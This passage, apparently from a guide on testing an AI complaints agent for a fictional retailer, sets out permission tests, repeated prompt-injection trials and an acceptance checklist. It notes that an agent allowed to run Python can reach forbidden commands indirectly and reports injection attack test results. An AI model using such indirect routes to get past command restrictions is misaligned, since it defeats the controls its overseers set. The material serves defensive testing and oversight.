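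The system must refuse each forbidden call and log the reason. The tester checks the payment ledger as well, because a refusal message doesn't prove that no money moved. She also tries permitted calls, such as a valid refund of exactly €100, to catch mistaken refusals.

The tester should try to produce each forbidden result with every tool the agent has. Users of Claude Code can write rules that let some commands run without asking for approval. Anthropic found that 5% of active users of the command-line version allowed any command. Another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because those programs can run other commands. A test that tried a forbidden command only directly could miss that the agent can run it through Python.

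Testing each fixed rule once per route is usually enough, because the rule gives the same answer every time. Tests of hidden instructions need repeated trials because a language model's responses can vary. Anthropic commissioned a test in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 attacks ten times each against several models. With the automated check on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models.

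If those attempts were independent, the success rate would be below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But ten runs of the same attack are similar, and counting only the 72 different attacks raises the limit to about 4%. Neither figure applies to new kinds of attack.

### An acceptance checklist for the complaints agent

The pass marks below suit the fictional retailer, and other organisations would need to choose their own. Before launch, the retailer can run the approval test with 30 planted errors on invented complaints, then continue to 120 in live work. If the agent or its reviewers fail a test, staff should handle the affected work by hand until they pass. The retailer also needs to repeat the affected tests after any change that resets the agent's record, such as a new model or tool.

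| Control | Test | Pass mark | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Compare 300 random citations with their passages | No more than seven fail to support their claim | Monthly |
| Omissions | Read 60 random files before their summaries | No summary lacks a fact that could change the decision | Monthly |
| Approval | Plant 120 errors among ordinary drafts | Reviewers catch at least 60 and reject no more than 5% of sound drafts | Every 12 weeks, at ten errors a week |
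| Reviewer workload | Track replies per hour and queue age, and compare catch rates at two loads | Nobody exceeds the limit, and no draft waits more than two hours | Daily for the figures, yearly for the comparison |
| Change log | Reverse a run of 300 records in a copy, including later edits | Staff can account for every record, no later edit disappears, and automatic repairs finish within an hour | Quarterly, and after database changes |
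| Recommendations | Switch the recommendation on 60 closed complaints | The upper end of the interval for the difference is below 30 points | Every six months, and after changes to the screen |
| Permissions | Break each rule through every available tool | The system refuses and logs every forbidden call, moves no money and accepts the permitted calls | Nightly, and before changes to tools or payments go live |
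| Stop switch | Turn off the agent's payments during a test run | No new payment starts, and staff find every unfinished case | Quarterly |
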